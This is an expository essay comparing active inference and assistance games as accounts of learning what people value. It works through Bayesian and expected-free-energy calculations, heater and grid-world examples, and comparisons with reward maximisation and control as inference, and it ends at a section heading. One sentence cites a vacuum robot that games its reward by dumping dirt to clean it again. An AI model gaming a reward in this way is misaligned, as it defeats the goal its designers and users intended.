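# Preferences as prior beliefs: active inference and the problem of learning what people value

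## What are active inference and assistance games, and why might they conflict?

Active inference is a theory of how living things, and perhaps some machines, perceive and act. It grew out of neuroscience in the 2000s, mostly through the work of Karl Friston at University College London. The theory holds that an animal has a model of what it expects to sense and acts to make those expectations come true, rather than to seek rewards.

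The computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others at Berkeley developed assistance games to describe mathematically a machine that helps a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. The person has a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each way the world could go, and the machine has to learn that function and act to maximize it. Friston's theory of people has no reward function. If the theory is right, the machine is trying to learn something that people either lack or have under another name.

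### Beliefs, surprise and free energy

A farmer who cannot see how good a field's soil is has to judge it from the harvest. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) uses this case to explain a generative model, which is a set of probabilities covering the hidden thing (the soil), the visible thing (the harvest) and the link between them. It is called generative because it can be used to generate imaginary harvests. Suppose the farmer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the soil is good. Good soil gives a poor harvest two years in ten, and bad soil seven years in ten. This year's harvest is poor.

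Bayes' theorem gives the farmer's new belief:

p(soil | harvest) = p(harvest | soil) × p(soil) / p(harvest)

The denominator is the total probability of a poor harvest under the model, whether or not the soil is good: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. Good soil accounts for 0.12 of that, so the farmer's belief in good soil drops from 60 percent to 0.12 / 0.40, or 30 percent.

Statisticians call that denominator the model evidence, because an observation supports a model that gave it high probability. Its negative logarithm, −ln p(harvest), is the surprise. The poor harvest has a surprise of −ln 0.40, about 0.92. A good harvest would have had a surprise of 0.51, and an event the model considered certain would have had a surprise of zero. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) points out that the word has caused a lot of confusion, since it has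 nothing to do with feeling startled. A fish out of water is in a very surprising state in this sense, regardless of what it feels.

With two kinds of soil the denominator takes one line of arithmetic. With many interacting hidden causes the sum can grow beyond what any brain or computer could add up. The way round this is to start from a guessed distribution, call it q, and improve it. That needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

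KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q(x) ln ( q(x) / p(x) )

The sum runs over every possibility x. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. If the farmer still believes 60/40 after the poor harvest, when Bayes' theorem gives 30/70, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.18, so the divergence is not an ordinary distance, and in more extreme cases the two values differ a great deal.

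Variational free energy is that divergence plus the surprise. With s for the hidden state and o for the observation:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The stubborn farmer's free energy is 0.19 + 0.92 = 1.11. Free energy, F, is an upper bound on surprise because a divergence is never negative. F also equals Σ q(s) ln ( q(s) / p(o, s) ), which depends only on the guess q and the joint probabilities already in the model. The farmer can therefore lower F step by step without first computing the right answer. If q can take any shape, it equals the right answer when F reaches its minimum.

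Revising beliefs about the soil can lower the farmer's free energy from 1.11 to 0.92 but no further, because it doesn't change the fact that the harvest was poor. To do better, the farmer has to act on next year's harvest, for instance by fertilising the field. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists the three ways an organism can lower its free energy: changing its beliefs (perception), changing the parameters of its model (learning), or changing the world and so its observations (action).

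### A short history of the principle

Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, proposed that perceivers rely on internal models to anticipate what they sense. He also defined thermodynamic free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, but he never connected the two ideas. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel did so in the 1990s with a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine. One pathway guessed the causes of inputs, another generated simulated inputs from guessed causes, and learning lowered a variational free energy. Like thermodynamic free energy, this quantity is an energy term minus an entropy term, but it does not measure physical energy, and Gottwald and Braun stress that its motivation is quite different.

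Friston first used the idea to interpret the responses of the cerebral cortex, then extended it to action, and then to life in general. An organism lasts only as long as it stays within a narrow range of states. Over its lifetime it must therefore avoid states that are improbable for its kind of creature, so anything that persists behaves as if it minimised surprise. This is the free energy principle, and active inference is its application to creatures that act. Supporters have applied these ideas widely, and Buckley and colleagues list uses ranging from the millisecond dynamics of neurons to evolution over tens of millions of years, including Freudian psychoanalysis. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) makes the more careful claim that if a system keeps its structure over time, one can model its dynamics as if they minimised free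 energy. This does not imply that a bacterium, or a person, computes logarithms.

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) report in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* that friends and colleagues always object that a creature that wants no surprises should close its eyes, or find a dark room and stay there. They reply that this describes going to bed rather well, but that it cannot last because the creature will eventually run short of water or sugar, and those are surprising states for it to be in. This answer works only if the creature's model already treats thirst as improbable, so it matters a great deal where such expectations come from.

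### Reward functions, and how to infer one

Economists, control engineers and most AI researchers describe goals in another way. They start from a decision process: a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. A reward function attaches a number to each state, or to each state and action together. The agent looks for the policy that brings in the most reward over time, which means the largest expected value of

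r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. (A policy here is a rule for choosing an action in any situation. Active-inference researchers mostly use the word for one particular sequence of actions.) Often the state is hidden, as the soil is from the farmer, and the agent then maximises the reward it expects given its beliefs about the state. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, go as far as a "reward hypothesis", which Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, quote: any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

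Specifying that number correctly is hard. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. So researchers have tried to infer the reward from behaviour instead. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined this task, inverse reinforcement learning, as determining the reward function that an actor is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time. The observer infers a person's goal from their choices, much as the farmer infers the soil from the harvest.

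To infer a person's goal from their actions, the observer needs a model of how goals produce actions. Early methods assumed that people act optimally. Later ones assume a "noisily rational" person, who picks an action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(a)), where Q(a) is the action's long-run reward under the goal in question and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choices are random and carry no information about the goal. Even flawless behaviour usually fits many reward functions, so the observer needs another rule to choose among them.

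### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with inferring a person's reward function and giving it to a robot. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself. The paper fixes this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the approach treats the robot as a passive observer, but a person who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would do more than make a cup efficiently in front of it. They would explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are, and let it try. The paper therefore models the person and the robot as players in one cooperative game, which later writers call an assistance game.

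| Component | What it is | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| States S | Ways the world can be | How many paperclips and staples the person owns, and which round it is |
| Actions, one set for each player | What each can do | The person makes two items in any mix; the robot makes 50 of each, or 90 of one kind |
| Transitions T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | New items join the stock |
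| Reward parameters Θ | The possible goals; only the person sees the true one, θ | A number from 0 to 1, the weight on paperclips |
| Reward function R | The score, which both players receive | θ for each paperclip, 1 − θ for each staple |
| Prior P₀ | Starting probabilities over states and goals, which both players know | Every θ equally likely |
| Discount factor γ | The weight on later rewards | Taken as 1, since there are only two rounds |

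The person moves first and the robot second. Suppose θ is 0.49, which slightly favours staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumes the person is working alone would infer from two staples that staples matter much more, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to the person. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, which loses 0.02 at first but gives the robot better information about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, where demonstrations designed to teach beat expert demonstrations on every measure they used.

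A robot's assumptions about the person can also lead it to make the wrong choice. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot build one of two block shapes together, and the robot again assumes the person is acting alone. Putting a block at the side is the only good move for the shape the person wants but one of two good moves for the other, so seeing it can at most double the robot's odds on the right shape. A robot that starts with 30 percent belief in that shape rises to 46 percent, still favours the wrong one, and builds it. If the starting belief is below one third, nothing the person does can prevent this. A robot that reads the move as a deliberate signal avoids the mistake.

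This formulation of assistance games makes three assumptions about the person. First, their reward parameters, θ, are drawn once, before the first move, and never change. Second, the person knows θ exactly from the start, so they never have to find out what they want. Third, their moves depend on θ, whether they choose optimally, noisily or with the aim of teaching the robot, so the robot can treat their behaviour as evidence about θ. Critics have disputed each of these assumptions.

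### Goals as expected observations

Active inference has no separate θ and represents an agent's goals as part of its expectations, using a probability distribution over observations that gives high probability to the ones the agent wants. Someone who likes coffee in the morning expects to taste it then, and walks to the kitchen to make that expectation come true. The agent chooses between plans by scoring each one on its expected free energy, which is related to the quantity above but concerns future observations and also gives credit for gaining information. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel used an early version of the theory to solve a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They specified the states the car should expect to occupy, and made no use of "reward, value or utility". Where a reward signal exists, Sajid and colleagues treat it as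 one more observation, which a given creature may or may not prefer.

On one reading, this removes the problem of inferring values. Friston, Adams and Montague argue in *What is value* (2012) that the usual account of value is circular, because it defines optimal behaviour as behaviour that maximises value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. For example, it says a person walked to the café because coffee is rewarding, but the evidence that coffee is rewarding is that the person walked there. If prior beliefs replace value, they argue, we can ask how learning and natural selection shaped those beliefs, as we can with any others. A machine would then learn what a person wants as part of learning how that person sees the world. Researchers at the company VERSES AI take this view in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), which proposes reaching aligned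 AI through agents that learn a good model of the world, including a good model of our preferences.

Treating preferences as prior beliefs may just be another way of describing utilities. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, take the log of the preference distribution and get a utility function back. If someone's preference distribution gives coffee a probability of 0.8 and tea 0.2, their utilities are −0.22 for coffee and −1.61 for tea. Sajid and colleagues, who favour active inference, concede that the contrast between rewards and prior preferences is "in one sense" a false one, but maintain that matching a distribution differs from maximising a score. If the contrast is false in every sense that matters, a machine watching the coffee drinker still has to infer a hidden quantity from what the person does, and an assistance game needs little more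 than new notation. But if people are trying to match a distribution, a robot that assumes they are maximising a score will misread some of what they do.

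## How does a preference work when it is written as a prior belief?

Ana's flat has one heater, and every evening she either switches it on or leaves it off. With the heater on, the flat is warm nine evenings in ten. With it off, the flat is warm three evenings in ten because of the neighbours' heating. Ana likes to be warm, and her preference distribution assigns a probability of 0.8 to a warm flat and 0.2 to a cold one.

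Ana has two probability distributions over the same evening. Her predictive distribution is a forecast, which changes with what she plans to do. If she leaves the heater off, she correctly expects the flat to be warm with probability 0.3. Her preference distribution stays at 0.8 and 0.2 whatever she plans. The 0.8 is the probability this distribution gives to warmth, not her estimate of how likely warmth is. A plan does well if its forecast comes close to the preference distribution.

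*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard algorithm for worlds with a finite number of states that change in time steps. The agent's model consists of four sets of numbers, conventionally labelled with letters.

| Letter | What it contains | Ana's values |
|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood | The probability of each observation, given the hidden state | She feels warm if the flat is warm and cold if it is cold |
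| B, transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Heater on: warm 0.9, cold 0.1. Heater off: warm 0.3, cold 0.7 |
| C, preferences | The preferred probability of each outcome | Warm 0.8, cold 0.2 |
| D, initial state | The probability of each state at the start | Warm 0.5, cold 0.5 |

### From a belief to a choice

To infer the present state, the agent combines its earlier belief with the latest observation, as the farmer did with the soil. Ana can feel whether her flat is warm when she is home, but suppose she is away and can check it only through a cheap thermometer linked to her phone. The thermometer always reads "warm" in a warm flat, but it also reads "warm" half the time in a cold one. If Ana starts from even odds and sees "warm", Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67, that the flat is warm. Da Costa and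 colleagues' agent keeps separate beliefs for each policy. These cover past and future states as well as the present one, so a new observation can also change the agent's beliefs about earlier states.

Next the agent forecasts future states by multiplying its belief about the present state by the transition probabilities for each action in a policy. It then applies A to forecast observations. Ana has two policies at home. With the heater on, her forecast is 0.9 warm and 0.1 cold, and with it off, 0.3 warm and 0.7 cold. The number of policies to compare grows quickly as she plans further ahead, reaching 1,024 over ten evenings. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that people drop a policy as soon as it looks much worse than the best one, but they accept that this only partly explains how anyone plans far ahead.

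The agent then scores each policy by its expected free energy, G:

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)]

Here π is the policy, Q(o | π) the forecast over observations, Q(s | π) the forecast over states, and C(o) the preference distribution. H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution, which is zero when the outcome is certain. The first term, risk, measures how far the forecast diverges from the preference. The second, ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state. Lower scores are better.

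At home the ambiguity is zero, because Ana's sensations tell her the temperature exactly. That leaves the risk:

Heater on: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037

Heater off: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = −0.294 + 0.877 = 0.583

Finally, the agent turns the scores into choice probabilities with a softmax function, which gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(−γG), where γ is the precision. At a precision of 1, "on" has a weight of exp(−0.037) = 0.964 and "off" has a weight of exp(−0.583) = 0.558. Ana therefore switches the heater on with probability 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.558), or about 63 percent.

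Precision determines how strongly the difference in scores affects Ana's choice. At a precision of 0 she would choose at random, at 4 she would switch the heater on 90 percent of the time, and at 10 she would almost always switch it on. Kaplan and Friston (2018), in *Planning and navigation as active inference*, interpret precision as the agent's confidence in its beliefs about policies. Da Costa and colleagues link it to the firing of dopamine neurons. Mathematically, precision plays the same role as β, the reliability parameter of the noisily rational person.

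The 63 percent also depends on Ana drawing a policy at random in these proportions, as the agent does in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026). The agent that Da Costa and colleagues use instead adds up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with each action and takes the action with the largest total. Under that rule, Ana would switch the heater on every evening. The calculations below use the random draw.

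### Ambiguity and information

Ambiguity starts to matter when Ana is away and relies on the thermometer. Suppose she can control the heater from her phone, and her preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 now apply to the thermometer's readings, since these are all she observes. With the heater on, the thermometer will read "warm" with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. With it off, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The risk is 0.094 for "on" and 0.061 for "off", so on risk alone Ana would do better to leave the heater off. The flat would usually be cold, but the faulty thermometer would still give her close to the mix of readings she wants.

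The ambiguity term reverses this. In a cold flat the reading is equally likely to take either of two values, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. In a warm flat the reading is certain, so its entropy is zero. The ambiguity is therefore 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.069 for "on" and 0.7 × 0.693 = 0.485 for "off". The totals are 0.163 and 0.546, and Ana switches the heater on 59 percent of the time. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes this effect as a preference for states that lead to well-predicted observations. The formula adds this preference to the one Ana set.

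The same score can be split in another way. Risk is the expected value of ln Q(o | π) minus the expected value of ln C(o), and the first of these is the entropy of the forecast with its sign reversed. If we subtract the ambiguity from the forecast's entropy, what remains is the amount the agent expects the observation to tell it about the hidden state, or the information gain. So:

G(π) = −(information gain) − (expected log preference)

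For Ana at home, the expected log preference with the heater on is 0.9 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = −0.362, and the information gain is 0.325. That gives 0.362 − 0.325 = 0.037, as before. With the heater off, the two numbers are −1.194 and 0.611, which give 0.583. The information gain is larger with the heater off because Ana is less sure how the evening will turn out, so she learns more by finding out. Subtracting the information gain narrows the gap between the two policies from 0.83 to 0.55.

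An agent may also be unsure about the numbers in its own model, such as how well a new heater works. Many versions of the formula therefore add a third term, novelty, which rewards policies that would help the agent learn about A or B. Kaplan and Friston describe its appeal as the chance to find out what would happen "if I did that".

Writing a preference as a distribution makes indifference harder to express, because equal probabilities favour an even mix of outcomes. If Ana did not care about the temperature and gave warm and cold 0.5 each, the risk would be 0.368 with the heater on and 0.082 with it off. She would lean towards "off" because it gives a more even mix of warm and cold evenings. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) handles indifference by letting the modeller leave a variable out of the preferences. The agent then in effect prefers whatever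 it predicts for that variable, so the variable's risk is zero under every policy.

### Why the preference counts as a belief

Active-inference researchers call C a prior belief because it helps to determine what the agent believes about its own behaviour. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, assume that a creature acts to make its prior beliefs come true and so minimises free energy. They argue that the creature must therefore also expect to choose policies with low expected free energy, G. If it didn't, it would infer that it was going to do something else and then do that, so it would no longer minimise free energy, which contradicts the assumption. Preferences help to determine G, and G determines the agent's prior belief about what it will do. Ana's preference for warmth therefore leads her to believe that she will probably switch the heater on.

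Parr and Friston also propose a second arrangement, in which preferences enter the model directly as beliefs about future observations. The agent's predictions then shift towards what it wants, and it favours the policies that require the smallest shift. The equation for choosing policies has the same form in both arrangements, but its inputs differ. Ana's forecast for an unheated evening stays at 0.3 in the first arrangement, while her preference raises it in the second.

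This use of the word "belief" has caused confusion. Many papers write P(o) both for the probability that the agent's model gives an observation and for the observation's preferred probability, and Parr and Friston treat the two as the same. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, object that they are different distributions and give a short proof of what goes wrong if one mixes them. The proof assumes that the forecast and the preference share the same likelihood and the same conclusions about the state after each observation. Writing Bayes' theorem for both and cancelling the likelihood then shows that the prior probability of each state is proportional to its preferred probability. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so they must be equal. Ana would have to believe, before she touched the heater, that the flat was warm with her preferred probability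 of 0.8. Champion and colleagues note that more recent presentations of the theory avoid the mistake.

### The same goal written in four ways

In most simulations the agent does not learn the numbers in C, so someone has to choose them. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found that researchers had paid hardly any attention to how to choose them, and tested how much the choice matters. Their simulated agents started in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right. They could see which tile they were on but had to learn what each of the four moves did. Each episode lasted five steps, enough for four moves, so there were 256 possible policies, six of which reach the goal.

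Torresan and colleagues gave all the agents the same final goal but wrote it in different ways. A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft goal spreads it across tiles, with more on those nearer the target. Some agents had the same preference distribution at every step. Others also had intermediate goals, with a separate distribution for each step that marked out a route. Kaplan and Friston had done something similar in a maze, where an agent that could plan only a few moves ahead pursued nearby subgoals on the way to a distant target. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

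| Preferences | Success in reaching the goal | Routes learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten agents in every episode from the 8th on | Settled on one |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn; below 100 percent in several episodes even after the 17th | Settled on one |
| Soft, without | Sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60 percent of agents in most episodes | Found all six |
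| Hard, without | Smaller drop around episode 50, then at least 60 percent of agents in most episodes | Found all six |

Without intermediate goals, soft-goal agents did slightly better overall, reaching the goal 15 percent of the time against 14.2 percent. These figures look like shares of time steps, in which case an agent could score at most 20 percent, because it can reach the goal only on the last of the five steps.

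The agents that did best, the hard-goal agents with a marked route, learned the least about their world. They kept to one path and remained uncertain about what would happen elsewhere on the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents that found all six routes would cope better if one were blocked, but did not test this.

The drop around episode 50 comes from the risk term. By then the agents without intermediate goals knew their usual routes well and had rarely tried some others, so their forecasts for those others were vague, and a vague forecast can have a lower risk than an accurate one. A hard goal might assign probability 0.92 to the target tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. If the agent is sure it will be on one of those other tiles, its risk for that step is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6. If it has no idea where it will be, it spreads its forecast evenly over all nine tiles,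 and its risk is only 1.9. A familiar route that reaches the target on the fourth move has a total risk of 13.9, because the agent knows its first three moves will leave it on other tiles. Four moves along a route it knows nothing about have a total risk of 7.6. This lower risk leads the agent to try the unfamiliar route, although that route usually fails.

Other parts of the calculation partly compensate. Torresan and colleagues' agents also weigh how well each policy fits the observations so far, which counts against policies with vague forecasts. Like Da Costa and colleagues' agent, they choose an action by adding up the support for it across all policies. Only the agents with hard goals and a marked route clearly ranked a successful policy first, but the others often reached the goal because enough of the successful policies agreed on the next move. That agreement might not be enough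 on a bigger grid or with noisy observations, and the experiment tested neither.

### Four formulas under one name

*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* defines expected free energy in terms of information gain and log preference. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) defines it in terms of risk and ambiguity, but measures the risk over hidden states instead of observations. Champion and colleagues counted four formulas in the literature called expected free energy and worked out how they relate.

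At home all four give Ana the same scores, because the state and the observation are the same. With the faulty thermometer, their scores differ. To compare them, we need a preference over states that matches Ana's preference over readings. If the flat is warm with probability 0.6, the thermometer reads "warm" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the matching preference is 0.6 for a warm flat and 0.4 for a cold one.

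| Formula | Ana at home: on, off | Ana away: on, off |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations, plus ambiguity | 0.037, 0.583 | 0.163, 0.546 |
| Minus information gain, minus expected log preference | 0.037, 0.583 | 0.163, 0.546 |
| Risk over states, plus ambiguity | 0.037, 0.583 | 0.296, 0.669 |
| Expected energy, minus the entropy of the forecast over states | 0.037, 0.583 | 0.296, 0.669 |

The expected energy is the average of −ln of the preferred probability of each state–observation pair. Champion and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The first two formulas are always equal, the last two are always equal, and the first pair never exceeds the second. The proof requires the preference distribution to use the same likelihood as the agent's model. In this example, Ana switches the heater on about 59 percent of the time whichever formula she uses. Champion and colleagues leave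 open how often the choice of formula changes behaviour in general.

The difference matters more for the theory's claim to derive behaviour from first principles. According to Champion and colleagues, the version with risk over states can be derived from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states, but it yields only two of the four formulas. The version with risk over observations yields all four, but nobody has rigorously derived it. Parr and Friston use this second version, so their argument that a creature must expect to minimise expected free energy does not settle which quantity it should minimise. Friston and colleagues have since shown that the formulas coincide in systems with almost no random noise. For noisy systems, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, build on a different result, that minimising expected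 free energy is equivalent to minimising ordinary variational free energy on a model with added "epistemic priors". This ties planning to the rest of the theory, but it leaves open why an agent should have those priors.

Champion and colleagues also show that the likelihood limits which preferences over observations an agent can have. To use their numbers, suppose that Ana's thermometer is right only 60 percent of the time, whether the flat is warm or cold. It would read "warm" 60 percent of the time if the flat were always warm and 40 percent if it were always cold, so any mixture of warm and cold evenings gives a figure between 40 and 60 percent. If Ana prefers "warm" readings with probability 0.8, the matching preference for a warm flat, p, must satisfy 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.8, which gives p = 2. She would have to prefer a warm flat with probability 2 and a cold one with probability −1,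 which is impossible. An agent can have any preference over observations only if each state always produces its own distinct observation.

As Champion and colleagues say, this does not make active inference incoherent. A modeller can put preferences on observations alone, or on states alone, and get an agent that plans sensibly. Problems arise when one model needs both, or when someone switches between formulas as if they were interchangeable. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) introduces preferences over both states and observations, and anyone who sets both has to check that they agree.

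Preferences over states are safer because they are always admissible, but they are harder to write down because the modeller needs to know what the states are. When a system learns its own states with a neural network, a state may be a list of numbers with no clear meaning, so it is easier to say which observations the agent should prefer.

Ana's 0.8 could be about the temperature of the flat or about the readings on her phone, and this changes how often she uses the heater when the thermometer is half-broken. If it is about the flat, her scores are 0.106 and 1.068, and she switches the heater on 72 percent of the time. If it is about the readings, she does so 59 percent of the time. Someone who wants to learn her preferences by counting the evenings she uses the heater would have to know, or guess, which of the two she cares about.

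## Is a prior preference the same thing as a reward?

Taking the logarithm of Ana's preference distribution, 0.8 for warm and 0.2 for cold, gives a reward function, and exponentiating that function recovers the distribution. In that sense a prior preference and a reward are the same thing, but agents use them differently. A reward maximiser averages the rewards of a plan's possible outcomes, whereas an active-inference agent compares the plan's whole forecast with the preference distribution. The two agents can therefore rank a pair of plans in opposite orders, even with the same 0.8 and 0.2.

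### Converting one into the other

To turn rewards into preferences, raise e to the power of each reward and divide by the total, so that the results add up to one:

C(o) = exp(βR(o)) / Σ exp(βR(o′))

R is the reward and β sets how strongly the agent cares about it. Suppose β is 1, a warm evening has a reward of 1.386 and a cold one has a reward of 0. The exponentials are 4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. The logarithms of these preferences differ by 1.386, just as the rewards do. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* uses this formula and treats log priors and rewards as interchangeable.

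Adding a constant to every reward changes neither the preference distribution nor the behaviour of a reward maximiser. Doubling both of Ana's rewards also leaves a reward maximiser's behaviour unchanged, but it raises the preference for warmth from 0.8 to 0.94. At a precision of 1, Ana then switches the heater on 80 percent of the time instead of 63. A preference distribution therefore specifies how much an agent cares, which a reward function alone does not. The noisily rational person assumed in inverse reinforcement learning also behaves differently when the scale of the rewards changes.

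Many simulations skip the conversion and treat the reward signal as an observation the agent prefers to see. Sajid and colleagues did this with FrozenLake, a simple grid game, and then removed the reward. Their active-inference agent kept exploring to improve its model of the game, while a Q-learning agent, which learns the long-run reward of each action by trial and error, did not. A Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent explored much like the active-inference agent, so the difference comes more from how each agent handles uncertainty than from replacing rewards with preferences.

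Sajid and colleagues also argue that preferences avoid a difficulty in writing reward functions, such as deciding whether an agent controlling a thermostat should earn reward only for turning on the heating in winter. On their account, the reward in reinforcement learning comes from the environment, while a preference belongs to the creature. This is a fair point about a robot in a laboratory, but it matters less in an assistance game, where the reward parameters already belong to the person. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) likewise describes active inference as control without an explicit reward function, but its model contains a distribution over preferred future observations, and the logarithm of that distribution would serve as a reward function.

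### Beliefs that reproduce a policy

In *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) argue that an agent with no reward function can carry out any optimal policy if it has the right prior beliefs about how the world will change. This is a stronger claim than that prior preferences and rewards can be converted into each other. They start with an ordinary decision problem that has rewards and a best policy, then give the agent a model in which the state changes as it would under that policy. The agent infers the present state, predicts the next one, and takes the action that makes its next observation least surprising on average.

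Suppose switching the heater on is the best policy for Ana. Her model then assigns a probability of 0.9 to the flat being warm, and it includes neither rewards nor the heater. Her average surprise is 0.325 if she switches the heater on and 1.643 if she leaves it off, so she switches it on to make her prediction come true.

This approach still depends on a reward, because someone needed it to find the best policy before writing that policy into Ana's beliefs. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they want to accommodate optimal control within active inference, not to propose another way of doing it.

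The recipe can also fail when the world involves chance. For example, a tenant who likes the cold might live in a well-insulated building, where the flat is warm 60 percent of the time with the heater off and 90 percent with it on. The best policy is to leave the heater off, so under the recipe the tenant believes that the flat will be warm with probability 0.6. Given that belief, the average surprise is 0.673 with the heater off and 0.551 with it on, because the tenant expects warmth more than cold and the heater makes warmth more likely. The tenant therefore turns the heater on, despite preferring the cold.

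A different belief fixes this by giving each next state a probability proportional to e raised to the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. The average log probability of an action's results then equals their average long-run reward plus a constant, so the least surprising action is always the best one. This supports the claim that suitable beliefs exist for any optimal policy, but those beliefs come from applying the conversion formula to long-run reward.

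Friston and colleagues illustrate a second version of their argument with the underpowered car on the hill. They divided position and velocity into 1,024 combinations and gave the agent five levels of acceleration. The agent already knew how the car moved. Its only goal was a belief that it would be at the parking place with zero velocity after 16 time steps, and it inferred which actions had to come before. The simulated car first drove away from the parking place, up the opposite slope, and then used the momentum to reach its goal. This shows that an agent can plan backwards from a belief about the future. Friston and colleagues point out that a reward for being parked at the last step would specify the same goal.

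Friston and colleagues want to replace rewards because they think explaining behavior by rewards is circular. But a prior belief inferred from Ana's use of the heater explains that use no better than a reward inferred from it. As they suggest, learning and evolution could explain the belief independently, but the same is true of a reward.

Economists have another way to avoid the circularity. Gottwald and Braun note that a person has a utility function only if their choices meet certain consistency conditions. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea has no utility function, so the theory can be wrong about them. Without such conditions, utility becomes as flexible as probability and can fit any behaviour. The circularity therefore comes from leaving the theory unconstrained, and it affects log preferences as much as rewards.

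### Conditioning on success

Control as inference, a method from reinforcement learning, also treats planning as a probability problem, but it keeps rewards. It adds a yes-or-no variable for success to the model. The probability of success given an outcome is e raised to the outcome's reward, and rewards are kept at or below zero so that this probability never exceeds one. The agent then assumes success and infers which action it probably took.

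If Ana's rewards are her log preferences, a warm evening counts as a success with probability 0.8 and a cold one with probability 0.2. Her chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 with the heater on and 0.38 with it off. Starting from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.74 / 1.12, or 66 percent, that Ana switched the heater on given that she succeeded, compared with 63 percent under active inference.

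*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two methods by where they put the goal. Control as inference leaves the agent's model of the world accurate and adds the goal as a separate variable. Active inference builds the goal into the model, which then predicts that the agent will get what it wants. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the same contrast as encoding goals through priors (active inference) or through conditioning (control as inference).

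This changes how the agent treats uncertainty. In the version that Millidge and colleagues derive for fixed plans, both methods start with a plan's negative expected log preference, and lower scores are better. Control as inference then adds ambiguity, while active inference subtracts information gain. When Ana is away and relies on the faulty thermometer, her negative expected log preference is 0.292 with the heater on and 0.708 with it off. Control as inference adds ambiguities of 0.069 and 0.485, for totals of 0.362 and 1.194. Active inference subtracts information gains of 0.129 and 0.162, which gives the earlier scores of 0.163 and 0.546. At a precision of 1, Ana would switch the heater on 70 percent of the time under control as inference and 59 percent under active inference.

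The two methods can also be made to agree. Millidge and colleagues show that if active inference puts the goal in the likelihood instead of the prior, its objective equals that of control as inference in a fully observed world. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control in a partly observed world. Standard active inference in a fully observed world equals KL control and state-marginal matching, which steer the states an agent visits towards a target distribution. Reinforcement learning therefore already includes algorithms that match a distribution. They differ from ordinary reward maximisation in their objective, and a choice between two boilers shows how much that matters.

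### Certain warmth or an 80 percent chance of it

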